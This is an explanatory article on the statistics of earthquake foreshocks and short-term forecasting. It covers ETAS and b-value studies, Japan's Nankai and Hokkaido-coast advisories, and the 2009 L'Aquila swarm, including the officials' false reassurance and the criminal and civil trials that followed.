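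The results depend heavily on the fitted values. The table gives a magnitude 5 earthquake a 1.1% chance of directly triggering another at least as large, while the Reasenberg-Jones constants give 9% within three days. If an ETAS model has too little clustering, it will produce too few foreshocks, and a real catalogue will seem to have too many. For this reason, Zhuang and Sornette warn against comparing real catalogues with a model whose clustering is artificially weak.

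### The search for an excess

Foreshocks would be more useful for prediction if some came from a process that leads to the mainshock, such as aseismic slip or fluid moving through the fault. If so, there should be more foreshocks than cascades alone would produce. Daniel Trugman and Zachary Ross renewed interest in this possibility in 2019 with a more detailed catalogue of southern California earthquakes. Ross and others had built it by searching old recordings for waveforms like those of about 284,000 known earthquakes. It contained more than 1.8 million earthquakes and was nearly complete down to magnitude 0.3, compared with 1.7 for the standard catalogue.

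Trugman and Ross examined 46 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more. For each, they counted the earthquakes within 10 kilometres over the previous 20 days and compared the count with the average local rate. They found unusually high activity before 33 mainshocks (72%), but before 22 (48%) when they used the standard catalogue. Live Science's *Most of California's Big Earthquakes Are Preceded by Ghostly 'Foreshocks'* reported that activity rose between three and 35 days before the mainshock. In a press release carried by PreventionWeb, Trugman said the work was moving towards statistical forecasts, "though not actual yes or no predictions".

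The weak point was the comparison with a constant average rate. Suppose an area averages five small earthquakes every 20 days. If they occurred independently, only about one period in 180 would have 12 or more, so a count of 12 would look remarkable. But an area could have the same average by having two earthquakes in nine periods out of ten and a burst of 32 in the tenth. A tenth of all periods would then have 12 or more, and most of those periods would not be followed by a mainshock.

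Martijn van den Ende and Jean-Paul Ampuero reanalysed the same 46 mainshocks in *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California* (2020). Using a statistical model that allowed for irregular gaps between earthquakes, they found significantly raised activity before only 15 mainshocks (33%). When they also allowed for changes in the background rate over time, only 18% of the sequences remained unexplained. They concluded that most earthquakes have no detectable foreshock sequence, even in a very complete catalogue.

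Trugman and Ross compared each sequence with past activity but did not test whether triggering could explain it. Moutote and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing the earthquake counts with those predicted by the ETAS model. They found an excess before 10 of 53 mainshocks, or 19%. If the model was right, only about 0.5 of the 53 should have passed their 1% threshold by chance. The cascade explanation therefore seems incomplete, although it accounts for most of what Trugman and Ross had found.

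Studies of other catalogues also found an excess of foreshocks. *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering* reports that in four regional catalogues, smaller earthquakes preceded larger ones more often and at greater distances than ETAS predicts. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) found that ETAS could not fully reproduce the rise in activity before mainshocks. Zhuang and Sornette remain unconvinced, pointing out that networks miss many small earthquakes just after a large one and that some researchers fit the model to unusually quiet periods. Both can make ETAS underestimate the number of foreshocks.

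A sequence with more foreshocks than ETAS predicts is also not necessarily a sign that a fault is building toward a large earthquake. Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi found such sequences in southern California mostly before mainshocks below magnitude 5.5. They were concentrated in areas of high heat flow, where swarms of small earthquakes are common. Elsewhere, foreshocks generally behaved as ETAS predicts. Hot fluids or slow slip could drive a swarm in which one earthquake happens to be larger than the rest, without leading to a damaging earthquake.

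### How the method changes the count

These studies differed in their catalogues, their mainshocks and their definitions of a foreshock, so it was hard to tell why their results disagreed. Khan, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Mainshock Selection, Earthquake Catalog and Definition on Foreshock Rate Estimates*, varied these choices one at a time. They first noticed that some supposed mainshocks were aftershocks of the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010. An aftershock has many earthquakes before it, so counting it as a mainshock inflates the proportion of mainshocks that appear to have foreshocks. They used stricter rules to remove aftershocks, which left 74 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more.

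Khan and colleagues found foreshocks before 46% of the mainshocks they studied in the standard catalogue, and up to 61% in the detailed one, when they assumed a constant background rate. Methods that allowed for past fluctuations in that rate gave 20 to 23% for the standard catalogue and 23 to 30% for the detailed one. The large benefit that Trugman and Ross saw from detecting more small earthquakes therefore came mostly from assuming a constant rate. Khan and colleagues' preferred estimate is about 25% for either catalogue.

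Cui and colleagues reached a similar result for mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more. They took 32 well-recorded sequences and deleted progressively larger earthquakes from the catalogue to imitate a poorer network. When they counted any earthquake within 20 days and 10 kilometres as a foreshock, the proportion of mainshocks with foreshocks dropped from 80 to 90% to about 40%. Many of the smallest "foreshocks" were just background activity. Methods that took account of clustering or past activity gave steadier results:

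| Study | What counts as foreshock activity | Mainshocks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Any earthquake of magnitude 1.5 or more nearby | 80 to 90% |
| Cui and colleagues | Any earthquake of magnitude 3 or more nearby | About 40% |
| Cui and colleagues | An earlier earthquake in the same cluster | About 40% |
| Cui and colleagues | More earthquakes than in 99% of earlier periods | 20 to 30% |
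| Khan and colleagues | More than past fluctuations would explain | About 25% |

Cui and colleagues tested two methods on artificial catalogues. The clustering method was 82% accurate, while comparison with earlier periods was 65% accurate. But the clustering method needs the whole cluster, including the mainshock and the earthquakes that follow it, so nobody can use it for a warning.

It works by linking each earthquake to an earlier one that is close in space and time. For two earthquakes separated by time t and distance r, the measure of closeness is:

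η = t × r^D × 10^(−bm)

D describes how earthquakes are spread over the map, m is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake, and a smaller η means a stronger link. A large earthquake can therefore be linked to aftershocks far away, while a small foreshock can be linked only to a mainshock very close to it. In October 2026 Prabowo and colleagues proposed using the later earthquake's magnitude instead. If b is 1, this makes η 1,000 times smaller for a magnitude 3 that precedes a magnitude 6, so the two are much more likely to be put in the same cluster.

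In southern California, using the reversed measure increased the number of foreshocks identified by almost 30 to 40% in some magnitude ranges. It also improved the count of small foreshocks in artificial ETAS catalogues, where every foreshock came from ordinary triggering. The additional foreshocks are therefore not evidence of a preparation process.

Even the preferred figure of 25% would support only a weak warning. At a place that has a magnitude 6 earthquake once a century, the chance of one occurring in any 20-day period is about 0.05%. If unusual activity, defined as an earthquake count that occurs in 1% of ordinary 20-day periods, precedes a quarter of mainshocks, it would raise that chance to about 1.3%, close to the chance after a single magnitude 5 earthquake.

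### The b-value traffic light

A forecaster might do better by looking at the proportion of small to large earthquakes instead of their number. Laboratory experiments suggest that the b-value, which measures this proportion, falls as stress rises. A mainshock relieves stress, so the b-value should be higher among its aftershocks, but it should stay low or fall if a larger earthquake is still to come.

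Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer turned this idea into a "traffic light" in 2019. After a moderate or large earthquake, they compare the b-value of the new sequence with the earlier value for the same stretch of fault. A fall of at least 10% gives a red light, meaning a larger earthquake may follow (*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, 2026). A rise of at least 10% gives green, and anything in between gives yellow.

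Two earthquake sequences in 2016 had suggested the rule. In central Italy, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Amatrice in August, and a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near Norcia two months later. At Kumamoto, Japan, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in April was followed about 28 hours later by a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. Gulia and Wiemer then applied the rule to 58 past sequences and reported that it classified 95% of them correctly.

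That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because very few of the 58 were foreshock sequences. If only 5% of sequences lead to a larger earthquake, someone who always gives a green light will also be right 95% of the time. The useful figures are the share of foreshock sequences that get a red light and the share of red lights that precede a larger earthquake, but two or three foreshock sequences are too few to estimate either.

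Measuring the b-value quickly is also difficult. Its standard error is roughly the b-value divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes, so 50 earthquakes give an error of about 14%. Even if the true b-value had not changed and the earlier value were known exactly, the new estimate would be at least 10% lower about 24% of the time. With 400 earthquakes this would happen about 2% of the time, but collecting that many takes longer, and *Models and Measures* notes that larger samples can hide brief changes. Networks also miss small earthquakes in the noisy hours after a large one, which makes the b-value look too low.

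The first new test came in July 2019 at Ridgecrest, California, where a magnitude 6.4 earthquake preceded a magnitude 7.1 by about 34 hours. Gulia, Wiemer and colleagues reported that their method would have given a red light after the first and a green light after the second. Kelian Dascher-Cousineau, Thorne Lay and Emily Brodsky repeated the analysis using a range of reasonable areas, periods and minimum magnitudes. The light was most often ambiguous, and they concluded that the result depended strongly on expert judgment.

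They also examined a sequence in Puerto Rico whose largest earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, struck in January 2020. The b-value dropped beforehand, as the rule requires, but it also dropped afterwards and was still low in mid-February. A red light at that point would have been a false alarm, because no larger earthquake followed.

Zhuang and Sornette cite a 2024 study in which Anna Maria Lombardi found no significant b-value changes in Italy, the source of one of the two founding examples, once she allowed for uncertainty. Quan and Gorse (2026), in *Using Seismic Statistical Features and VQ-VAE to Improve Spatiotemporal Seismicity Predictability*, consider the evidence strong in some settings but doubt that the b-value alone predicts earthquakes more generally. Supporters are still refining the method. For example, *Changes in seismicity pattern due to the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake sequence*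 (2021) uses the Kumamoto record to suggest improvements.

A low b-value before a mainshock would not prove that stress was rising either. *Mainshocks are aftershocks of conditional foreshocks* shows that ETAS also produces low b-values before mainshocks. Larger earthquakes trigger more earthquakes, so they are more likely to have triggered the mainshock. Foreshocks are therefore larger on average than other earthquakes, which lowers their b-value. The paper describes this as real precursory information, but an ETAS forecast already uses the magnitudes. The traffic light would have to outperform that forecast in a prospective test.

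### Tohoku, March 2011

On 9 March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Miyagi, in north-eastern Japan. Two days later the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake began close by, and its tsunami caused most of the more than 18,000 deaths and disappearances. The first earthquake is now among the best-known foreshocks, but on 9 March it looked like many others. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had struck off the same coast in 1978 and 2005, and no giant earthquake had followed.

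The Reasenberg-Jones formula would not have changed that impression, because with the Californian constants it gives about a 0.3% chance that a magnitude 9 will follow a magnitude 7.3 within three days. That figure assumes the Gutenberg-Richter law holds up to magnitude 9 on that part of the plate boundary. Japan's official assessment was that earthquakes there would be about magnitude 7.5 to 8, so a forecaster who relied on it would have put the chance of a magnitude 9 near zero.

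Researchers later identified possible precursors in the sequence. Aitaro Kato and colleagues reported in 2012 that small earthquakes had twice moved towards the place where the mainshock began, once in February and again after 9 March. They interpreted this as a sign of slow slip on the plate boundary. Other researchers reported a falling b-value. Neither pattern could have served as a warning without a record of how often it occurs when no large earthquake follows.

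A similar sequence occurred off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, in July 2025, when a magnitude 7.4 earthquake came ten days before one of magnitude 8.8. *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2025) found that a period of increased activity began at the time of the first earthquake. The study describes the coincidence as striking but does not settle whether the first earthquake helped cause the second. Calculated with the Californian constants, the chance of such a large earthquake within ten days would have been about 0.6%.

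### Japan's advisories

A 1978 law allowed Japan's prime minister to declare an emergency if precursors recorded by instruments showed that a great earthquake was imminent in the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo. The government abandoned this approach in 2017, after its experts concluded that earthquakes could not be predicted that reliably. The replacement system uses data on how often large earthquakes have been followed by larger ones.

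The new system covers the Nankai Trough, the plate boundary off south-western Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) can issue the lower-level advisory after an earthquake of at least magnitude 7, or if the boundary starts to slip in an unusual way. People are then asked to carry on as normal while checking their supplies and escape routes. The higher level follows an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on part of the boundary, and includes evacuating some coastal residents for a week.

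Japan also changed how it describes earthquake sequences after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned people about aftershocks following the first earthquake, but a larger one struck the next night. The government's earthquake committee then advised officials to avoid the word "aftershock" in early announcements, because it suggests the worst is over. Officials now tell people to expect further shaking of similar strength.

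JMA issued its first Nankai advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki, on the southern island of Kyushu. It put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about one in several hundred. This estimate was based on 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide, six of which (about 0.4%) were followed within seven days by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The official long-term forecast at the time gave a 70 to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09% a week, so the risk during the advisory was four to five times the usual level.

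No great earthquake occurred, and the government ended its call for special caution on 15 August. By then, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some bullet trains had run more slowly, towns had closed beaches in the middle of the summer holidays, and shoppers had bought up water and rice. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated the lost travel spending at about 196 billion yen.

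If the risk of a great earthquake was 0.4%, precautions costing that much would have to save about 47 trillion yen when one struck to break even. That is about a sixth of the total damage in the government's worst case, and cancelled holidays would not protect buildings or factories. The better argument for caution is the potential death toll, which is almost 300,000 in the same worst case, mostly from the tsunami. But people could reduce that danger at little expense by learning their escape routes, as recommended in the advisory. Much of the cost came from cancellations, which were not part of that advice.

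JMA convened its experts after a magnitude 6.6 earthquake in the same waters in January 2025, but the earthquake was below the threshold and they issued no advisory. The next advisory came under a separate system for the coast from Hokkaido southwards, which the government had set up in 2022 with the Tohoku foreshock as one of its models. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, in northern Japan, late on 8 December 2025, and JMA issued the system's first advisory early the next morning. JMA put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about 1%. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake followed on 12 December, but nothing larger occurred before the advisory ended.

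Both outcomes were likely under the stated probabilities, but they barely test those probabilities. If the Nankai figure is right, JMA would have to issue about 165 such advisories to have an even chance that a great earthquake would follow at least one within a week.

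## L'Aquila: the swarm, the reassurance and the trial

Small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, the capital of the Abruzzo region in central Italy, in late 2008. Officials published no probability of a larger earthquake, whereas Japan's advisories give the public a probability and advice on what to do. On 6 April 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in the city and nearby towns. Three and a half years later a court convicted six experts and a senior civil-protection official of manslaughter, ruling that they had reassured residents who would otherwise have gone outdoors. Higher courts later cleared the six experts.

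### The swarm and the radon predictions

L'Aquila was known to be at high risk of earthquakes. EERI (2009), a report by American earthquake engineers, lists at least five that severely damaged the city in 700 years, or one every 140 years on average. The national hazard map of 2004 put the city in one of the most dangerous zones in Italy. But geologists had only roughly mapped the fault that broke and had left it out of the national database, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government appointed after the earthquake.

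The tremors began in October 2008. Hall's *At Fault?* (*Nature*, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count: 69 in January 2009, 78 in February, 100 in March and 57 in the first five days of April. Buildings cracked and schools often closed as a precaution. Local people interviewed for *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* said the area had no civil-protection plans. On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock, the largest so far, led the mayor, Massimo Cialente, to evacuate several public buildings and close a primary school for inspection.

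Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the nearby Gran Sasso physics laboratory, was meanwhile issuing earthquake predictions. He had built four radon detectors and believed that radon emissions fluctuated in the 24 hours before an earthquake. He posted the readings on a website and gave predictions to journalists and to a network of people he reached by mobile phone. Jordan and colleagues count at least two false alarms, on 17 February and 30 March. They interviewed Giuliani and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the April earthquake. The Guardian nevertheless called him "The Man Who Predicted An Earthquake".

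Radon has general weaknesses as a precursor, and a prediction of an unspecified shock within 24 hours is also hard to get wrong during a swarm. The area had 100 tremors in March, more than three a day on average. If they had come at random, at least one would have followed 96% of all readings within 24 hours, whatever the detector showed. Real tremors cluster, so the true share was lower, but such a prediction would still have come true very often by chance.

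His warnings frightened people and irritated officials. l'Unità (2010) published a wiretapped call of 12 March in which an aide told Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, that Giuliani was again forecasting a devastating earthquake for that night. Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for causing a false alarm. On 30 March officials reported him and, by Giuliani's account, forbade him to make public statements.

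### The meeting of 31 March

The same day, Bertolaso phoned Daniela Stati, the regional official responsible for civil protection. According to a wiretap quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, he told her he had ordered a meeting of experts in L'Aquila to silence "any imbecile" and calm people's worries. He called the meeting a "media operation" and claimed that small shocks helped by releasing energy. But his department's press release said the purpose was to give citizens all the information scientists had about the recent tremors.

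The experts belonged to, or advised, the Major Risks Commission, which normally met in Rome behind closed doors. This meeting lasted about an hour, with nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists in the room. Enzo Boschi, then president of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV), complained in a letter that the meeting was irregular and that he did not know many of the people there. A document of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, quotes the passage. Boschi later told Hall that the meeting was meant to calm the population, and that the scientists only understood this afterwards.

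The official minutes, the opening of which Blitz Quotidiano published, record that when asked about a repeat of the 1703 earthquake that destroyed the city, Boschi said it was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. They also record that any prediction lacks a scientific basis, and that the recent shocks had produced sharp but brief accelerations, with movements of only a few millimetres, and were unlikely to damage anything except brittle parts of buildings. This reasonably described the shocks people had already felt, but did not address what a larger one would do.

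One sentence in the minutes is ambiguous. In Jordan and colleagues' English version, the experts saw no reason to consider a sequence of small earthquakes "a sure precursor" of a strong one. That claim is correct, because most swarms end without a large earthquake. The Italian text has no word for "sure", so a reader could take it to mean that the swarm did not change the chance of a large earthquake, which is false because earthquakes cluster.

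Boschi told Hall that the minutes were prepared only after the earthquake, so residents could not have read them in time, and whoever settled the wording already knew what had happened. This makes the minutes weaker evidence of what the experts said than a record completed on the night of the meeting. The trial judge also examined a draft and heard testimony from people who had attended.

### What residents heard

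Residents heard mainly from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department. In a television interview he said there was "no danger" and that scientists kept assuring him it was "a favourable situation because of the continuous discharge of energy". When the journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

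De Bernardinis recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, but the station broadcast it afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion. After the meeting, he also gave a press conference with the mayor, a regional official and Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who had chaired the experts. Boschi says he had already left by then, and that nobody can find a recording of the press conference (Blitz Quotidiano). The commission did not issue its usual formal statement, so these appearances were the only public account of the meeting.

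It is unclear where De Bernardinis got the idea of a discharge of energy. His lawyer maintained that he had only repeated what the commission's scientists told him. Two of the experts at the meeting, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the idea, and the official minutes do not mention it. But Bertolaso had used the same argument by phone the day before.

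Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon in L'Aquila, told Hall that when he was a child, his father took the family outside after any tremor, and they spent the night in a small square. Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April 2009, a magnitude 3.9 shock frightened Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter. He remembered the message that each shock made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay in their flat. The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and the building collapsed. Rescuers pulled him out six hours later, but his wife and daughter had died.

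### Why small shocks had not made the city safer

Arithmetic shows that the energy claim is wrong. According to the minutes, no shock had exceeded magnitude 2.7 before 30 March. Even if all 247 tremors from January to March had been that large, together they would have released about twice the energy of the magnitude 4.1 shock and about a thousandth of the energy of the 6 April earthquake. The local magnitude scale put the April earthquake at 5.9, which would raise the share to only 0.4%. A much longer swarm would have made little difference, because small earthquakes are not numerous enough to match the energy of a large one.

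The claim was also wrong about the direction of the risk. An earthquake relieves stress on the patch of fault that slips but can increase it on the surrounding rock, which is one reason earthquakes trigger others. A swarm therefore makes a large earthquake more likely over the following days, although the chance usually remains very small. De Bernardinis could truthfully have said that such swarms were common in central Italy and rarely led to disaster. Instead he told people that the tremors were making them safer, which removed their reason to take precautions.

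### How far the risk had risen

No official estimate reached the public before the earthquake, but researchers had published relevant figures. In 1988 Giuseppe Grandori, an earthquake engineer in Milan, and his colleagues studied past swarms in three other Italian areas. They found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2% of the time. Grandori thought L'Aquila was probably similar. Thomas Jordan, the international commission's chairman, told Hall that such a shock can raise the short-term risk between 100-fold and nearly 1,000-fold, but the probability stays very low. In its report, his commission estimated that short-term probabilities are typically below 1% a day.

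These can be compared with the city's history and with the Reasenberg-Jones formula for foreshocks:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a large earthquake |
|---|---|
| Five damaging earthquakes in 700 years | 0.014% in a week |
| Reasenberg-Jones, Californian constants, after the magnitude 4.1 shock | 0.2% in a week (magnitude 6 or more) |
| Grandori's past swarms | 2% within several days |
| Jordan's range, applied to the city's history | 0.2 to 2% in a day |

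The estimates differ about tenfold, partly because each uses a different definition of a large earthquake. The Reasenberg-Jones figure is probably too low because it is based on only one tremor. All the estimates put the risk far above its usual level, but low enough that an alarm would very probably have been false.

*Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) combined changing earthquake probabilities with expected losses and the cost of acting to test whether an alarm would have been worthwhile. The swarm had clearly raised the daily earthquake probability, but not enough to reach the paper's threshold for evacuating vulnerable buildings.

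A rough calculation shows why. About 200 people died in the city centre, which had fewer than 10,000 residents. If the probability of such an earthquake in a given week was 0.2%, evacuating 10,000 people for that week would save 0.4 lives on average. At 2%, it would save four. Officials would have to house all 10,000 for seven nights, and probably do so again after the next moderate shock.

By the same figures, a resident of the centre who slept indoors that week had between a 1 in 25,000 and a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying in an earthquake. In Onna, a village where 41 of 350 people died, the risk was about six times higher. Some families would accept that risk, while others would rather spend an uncomfortable night outdoors, as Vittorini's father had done. The case against a general evacuation therefore did not justify telling residents that they had nothing to fear.

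### The prosecution's case

In August 2009 a group of citizens filed a complaint against the seven men: De Bernardinis; Barberi; Boschi; Selvaggi; Eva; Gian Michele Calvi, an earthquake engineer; and Mauro Dolce, who ran the Civil Protection Department's seismic-risk office. Many scientists abroad believed that the men faced trial for failing to predict an earthquake. More than 5,000 signed an open letter objecting on those grounds, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science called the charges "unfair and naive". *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) describes the case as one of the most misunderstood events in recent disaster research.

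Prosecutors charged the seven with negligently assessing the risk and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). The charge named 37 people who died and five who were injured, and alleged that they had stayed indoors solely because of this conduct. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall, "I'm not crazy. I know they can't predict earthquakes."

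Picuti argued that Italian law required the commission to assess risk, which depends on the strength of the buildings and the number of people in them as well as the chance of an earthquake. Barberi himself had led a 1999 survey that put more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Yet the experts hardly discussed the buildings and gave residents no advice about what to do. Boschi also complained in his own letter that they had not discussed "even minimally" what actions to take. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, refused to sign the open letter partly because nobody had reminded residents how to prepare.

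This part of the case did not depend on anyone being able to predict earthquakes. Advice to check exits, or to leave a weak building after a strong shock, would have been sensible at any of the probabilities in the table. Some of the charge was less convincing, because it treated the statements that nobody can predict earthquakes and that predictions have no scientific basis as contradictory, although they mean almost the same thing. Saying that nobody could predict an earthquake did conflict with telling the public that there was no danger.

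### The scientists' case

The scientists said their advice had been correct. They had said that earthquakes were unpredictable and that a large one was unlikely soon, but that they could not rule it out. Boschi said they had also described Abruzzo as the most seismically dangerous region in Italy. Selvaggi told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a hazard map with L'Aquila in purple, the highest category, and would do the same again. He had earlier told Hall that in such a high-risk area nobody could ever say there was no problem, even without a swarm.

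They also denied responsibility for what officials said in public. De Bernardinis had recorded his interview before they met, and most of them did not take part in the press conference. They understood their job as advising the Civil Protection Department, which would decide what to tell residents. If courts could convict advisers for an official's misleading summary, experts might refuse to advise or might exaggerate every risk. Boschi's lawyer, Marcello Melandri, predicted many more false alarms.

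Melandri also argued that an unpublished discussion could not have caused anyone's death. The minutes were published only after the earthquake, so no resident could have relied on them. This is a good argument against the claim that the wording of the minutes misled people, but a weaker one against the charge that the experts failed to inform residents, because without a written statement De Bernardinis's interview went uncorrected.

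### Did the reassurance cause deaths?

To convict, the court had to find that particular people would have gone outdoors if officials had not reassured them. Lawyers call this psychological causation, because the alleged cause works by changing someone's decision. Relatives testified about what the victims had heard, what they usually did after tremors and what they did on the last night. Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter Ilaria died, later said the young people in her building went to bed at two in the morning because they believed more small shocks meant more energy released (VelvetMAG, 2022).

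Such testimony can be strong evidence about one family, particularly if they had always gone outside before and stopped after 31 March. But relatives recalled the conversations after the disaster, when they knew what the decision had led to, and the defence argued that this made their memories unreliable. People also had other reasons to stay in bed, including cold, tiredness and months of tremors that had done little harm. To estimate the effect on the whole city, researchers would need to know how many people slept outside after comparable shocks before and after the interview.

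The courts disagreed about how to connect the reassurances to residents' decisions. According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), the trial court relied on the theory of social representations, which describes how groups come to share an understanding of something unfamiliar. The appeal court instead used what Italian law calls maxims of experience, or general knowledge about how people usually behave.

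After 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven on 22 October 2012. The index of the judgment shows that he accepted the causal link for 29 of the 37 deaths and four of the five injuries. He sentenced each man to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested, and banned them permanently from public office. He also awarded €7.8 million in damages.

Billi gave his reasons in a document of more than 900 pages. Blitz Quotidiano reported that he found the experts' statements approximate, generic and ineffective, and thought lives could have been saved. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he considered their guilt "particularly high" because they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. One heading in the Tribunale di L'Aquila's index describes the content of the minutes and the interviews as identical. This is hard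 to accept, because the minutes left open the possibility of a large earthquake, whereas De Bernardinis said there was no danger.

### The acquittals and the remaining conviction

On 10 November 2014 a three-judge appeal court acquitted the six experts. It convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths, cleared him over the other 16 and reduced his sentence to two years. Residents outside the courtroom shouted "shame". The court held that the gathering of 31 March met none of the legal criteria for a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, which weakened the argument that the law had obliged the experts to inform the public.

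On 20 November 2015, the Supreme Court of Cassation rejected all the appeals against the six acquittals, as INGV announced. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). His sentence was suspended.

| Stage | Six experts | De Bernardinis | Deaths linked to the reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment, May 2011 | Charged | Charged | 37 alleged |
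| Trial, October 2012 | Six years each | Six years | 29 |
| Appeal, November 2014 | Acquitted | Two years | 13 |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittals confirmed | Conviction upheld | 13 |

Blitz Quotidiano's report on the Supreme Court ruling lists 29 deaths in De Bernardinis's case, a figure apparently taken from the original trial. Even the indictment linked only about an eighth of the 309 deaths to the reassurance. More than 200 other legal inquiries followed the earthquake, and most examined why particular buildings had collapsed.

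Lucile Jones of USGS, who had worked on the Parkfield alert probabilities, thought the appeal verdict was appropriate. She saw nothing criminally negligent in the scientists' technical analysis, while De Bernardinis had publicly played down the risk. But she did not think the acquittals endorsed how seismologists worked, and said seismologists had to take responsibility for how others communicated their findings. Vittorini thought the remaining conviction confirmed that the state had made a mistake in L'Aquila.

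Some lawyers thought that even this conviction stretched the law. *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), published in an Italian criminal-law yearbook, is a debate about the Supreme Court's reasons. Domenico Notaro, one of the contributors, noted that the court had accepted the experts' view that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake. It still found an official negligent, because it held that negligence requires only a concrete possibility of harm. Notaro feared that officials would then have to guard against any danger that science could not exclude. But he welcomed the court's retreat from its standard in an earlier case, about the 1998 landslides at Sarno, where it had expected officials to plan for the most destructive outcome they could imagine.

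### The civil judgments

Blitz Quotidiano reported that the acquittals also led the state to write to victims' relatives, asking them to return provisional damages from the first trial. The state sent the letters before the Supreme Court had ruled.

In October 2022 a civil court in L'Aquila awarded damages over the collapse of a six-storey building in Via Campo di Fossa, where more than two dozen people had died. But it assigned about 30% of the blame to the victims because they had gone back to sleep after two tremors that night. Piccinini, whose daughter was among the victims, replied that they had stayed because officials had reassured them. She said no earlier civil judgment over the earthquake had blamed the victims. The court rejected the claims against the city, which then asked the families to pay its legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro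 ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023).

In July 2024 an appeal court denied damages to the families of seven students who had died in another building. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that the court attributed the deaths to the students' "incautious" decision to stay inside, not to the authorities' handling of the emergency. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* adds that the ruling cleared the prime minister's office of liability.

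In the criminal case, the Supreme Court had found that an official's reassurance led some people to stay indoors, but these civil judgments treated staying indoors as carelessness. Both findings can be correct if they concern different people, because each claim depends on what the victim had heard and would otherwise have done. But the civil courts expected residents to see a danger that a senior official had publicly denied a few days earlier.

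### Publishing the probability

Bertolaso's department had by then received advice on how to handle the next swarm. Soon after the earthquake, he had appointed Jordan's commission of ten scientists from nine countries. It released its main findings in October 2009 and its full report in May 2011. Bertolaso and Dolce, who were closely involved in the events before the earthquake, gave the commission its instructions. This is a reason to be cautious about the commission's short account of those events, though not about its review of the science.

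The commission found that no precursor had yet produced a successful method of short-term prediction. It recommended operational earthquake forecasting instead, in which an official body continually updates and publishes the probability of damaging earthquakes. The models, such as ETAS, use the earthquake catalogue and do not need a precursor. INGV had already started issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts on 7 April 2009, the day after the earthquake, and later tests showed that they tracked the sequence well.

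Under the commission's proposals, forecasters would test each model on past data and then keep testing it prospectively against long-term forecasts and rival models. Governments would compare the costs and benefits and decide in advance what probability should trigger each level of alert. Officials would use research on risk communication to write their messages. In L'Aquila, such a system would have produced a probability every day, including during quiet periods, so nobody would have needed to call a special meeting to calm people.

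The commission's main argument for publishing a regular bulletin was that people are more likely to listen to someone like Giuliani when officials say nothing. A bulletin would also have made it harder for De Bernardinis to claim that the risk was falling. And it would have let people choose their own precautions, which matters because a precaution that makes no sense for a whole city may be easy for one household.

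But the commission conceded that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts of large earthquakes protect people much better than long-term hazard maps alone. None of the six countries it surveyed, including Japan and the United States, had a full national system for regularly updating forecasts. The probabilities typically stay below 1% a day even after rising a hundredfold, and officials have little experience of acting on such numbers. Publishing them could also falsely reassure people, because a resident told that the chance was 0.2% might reasonably conclude that the city was 99.8% safe and go back to bed.

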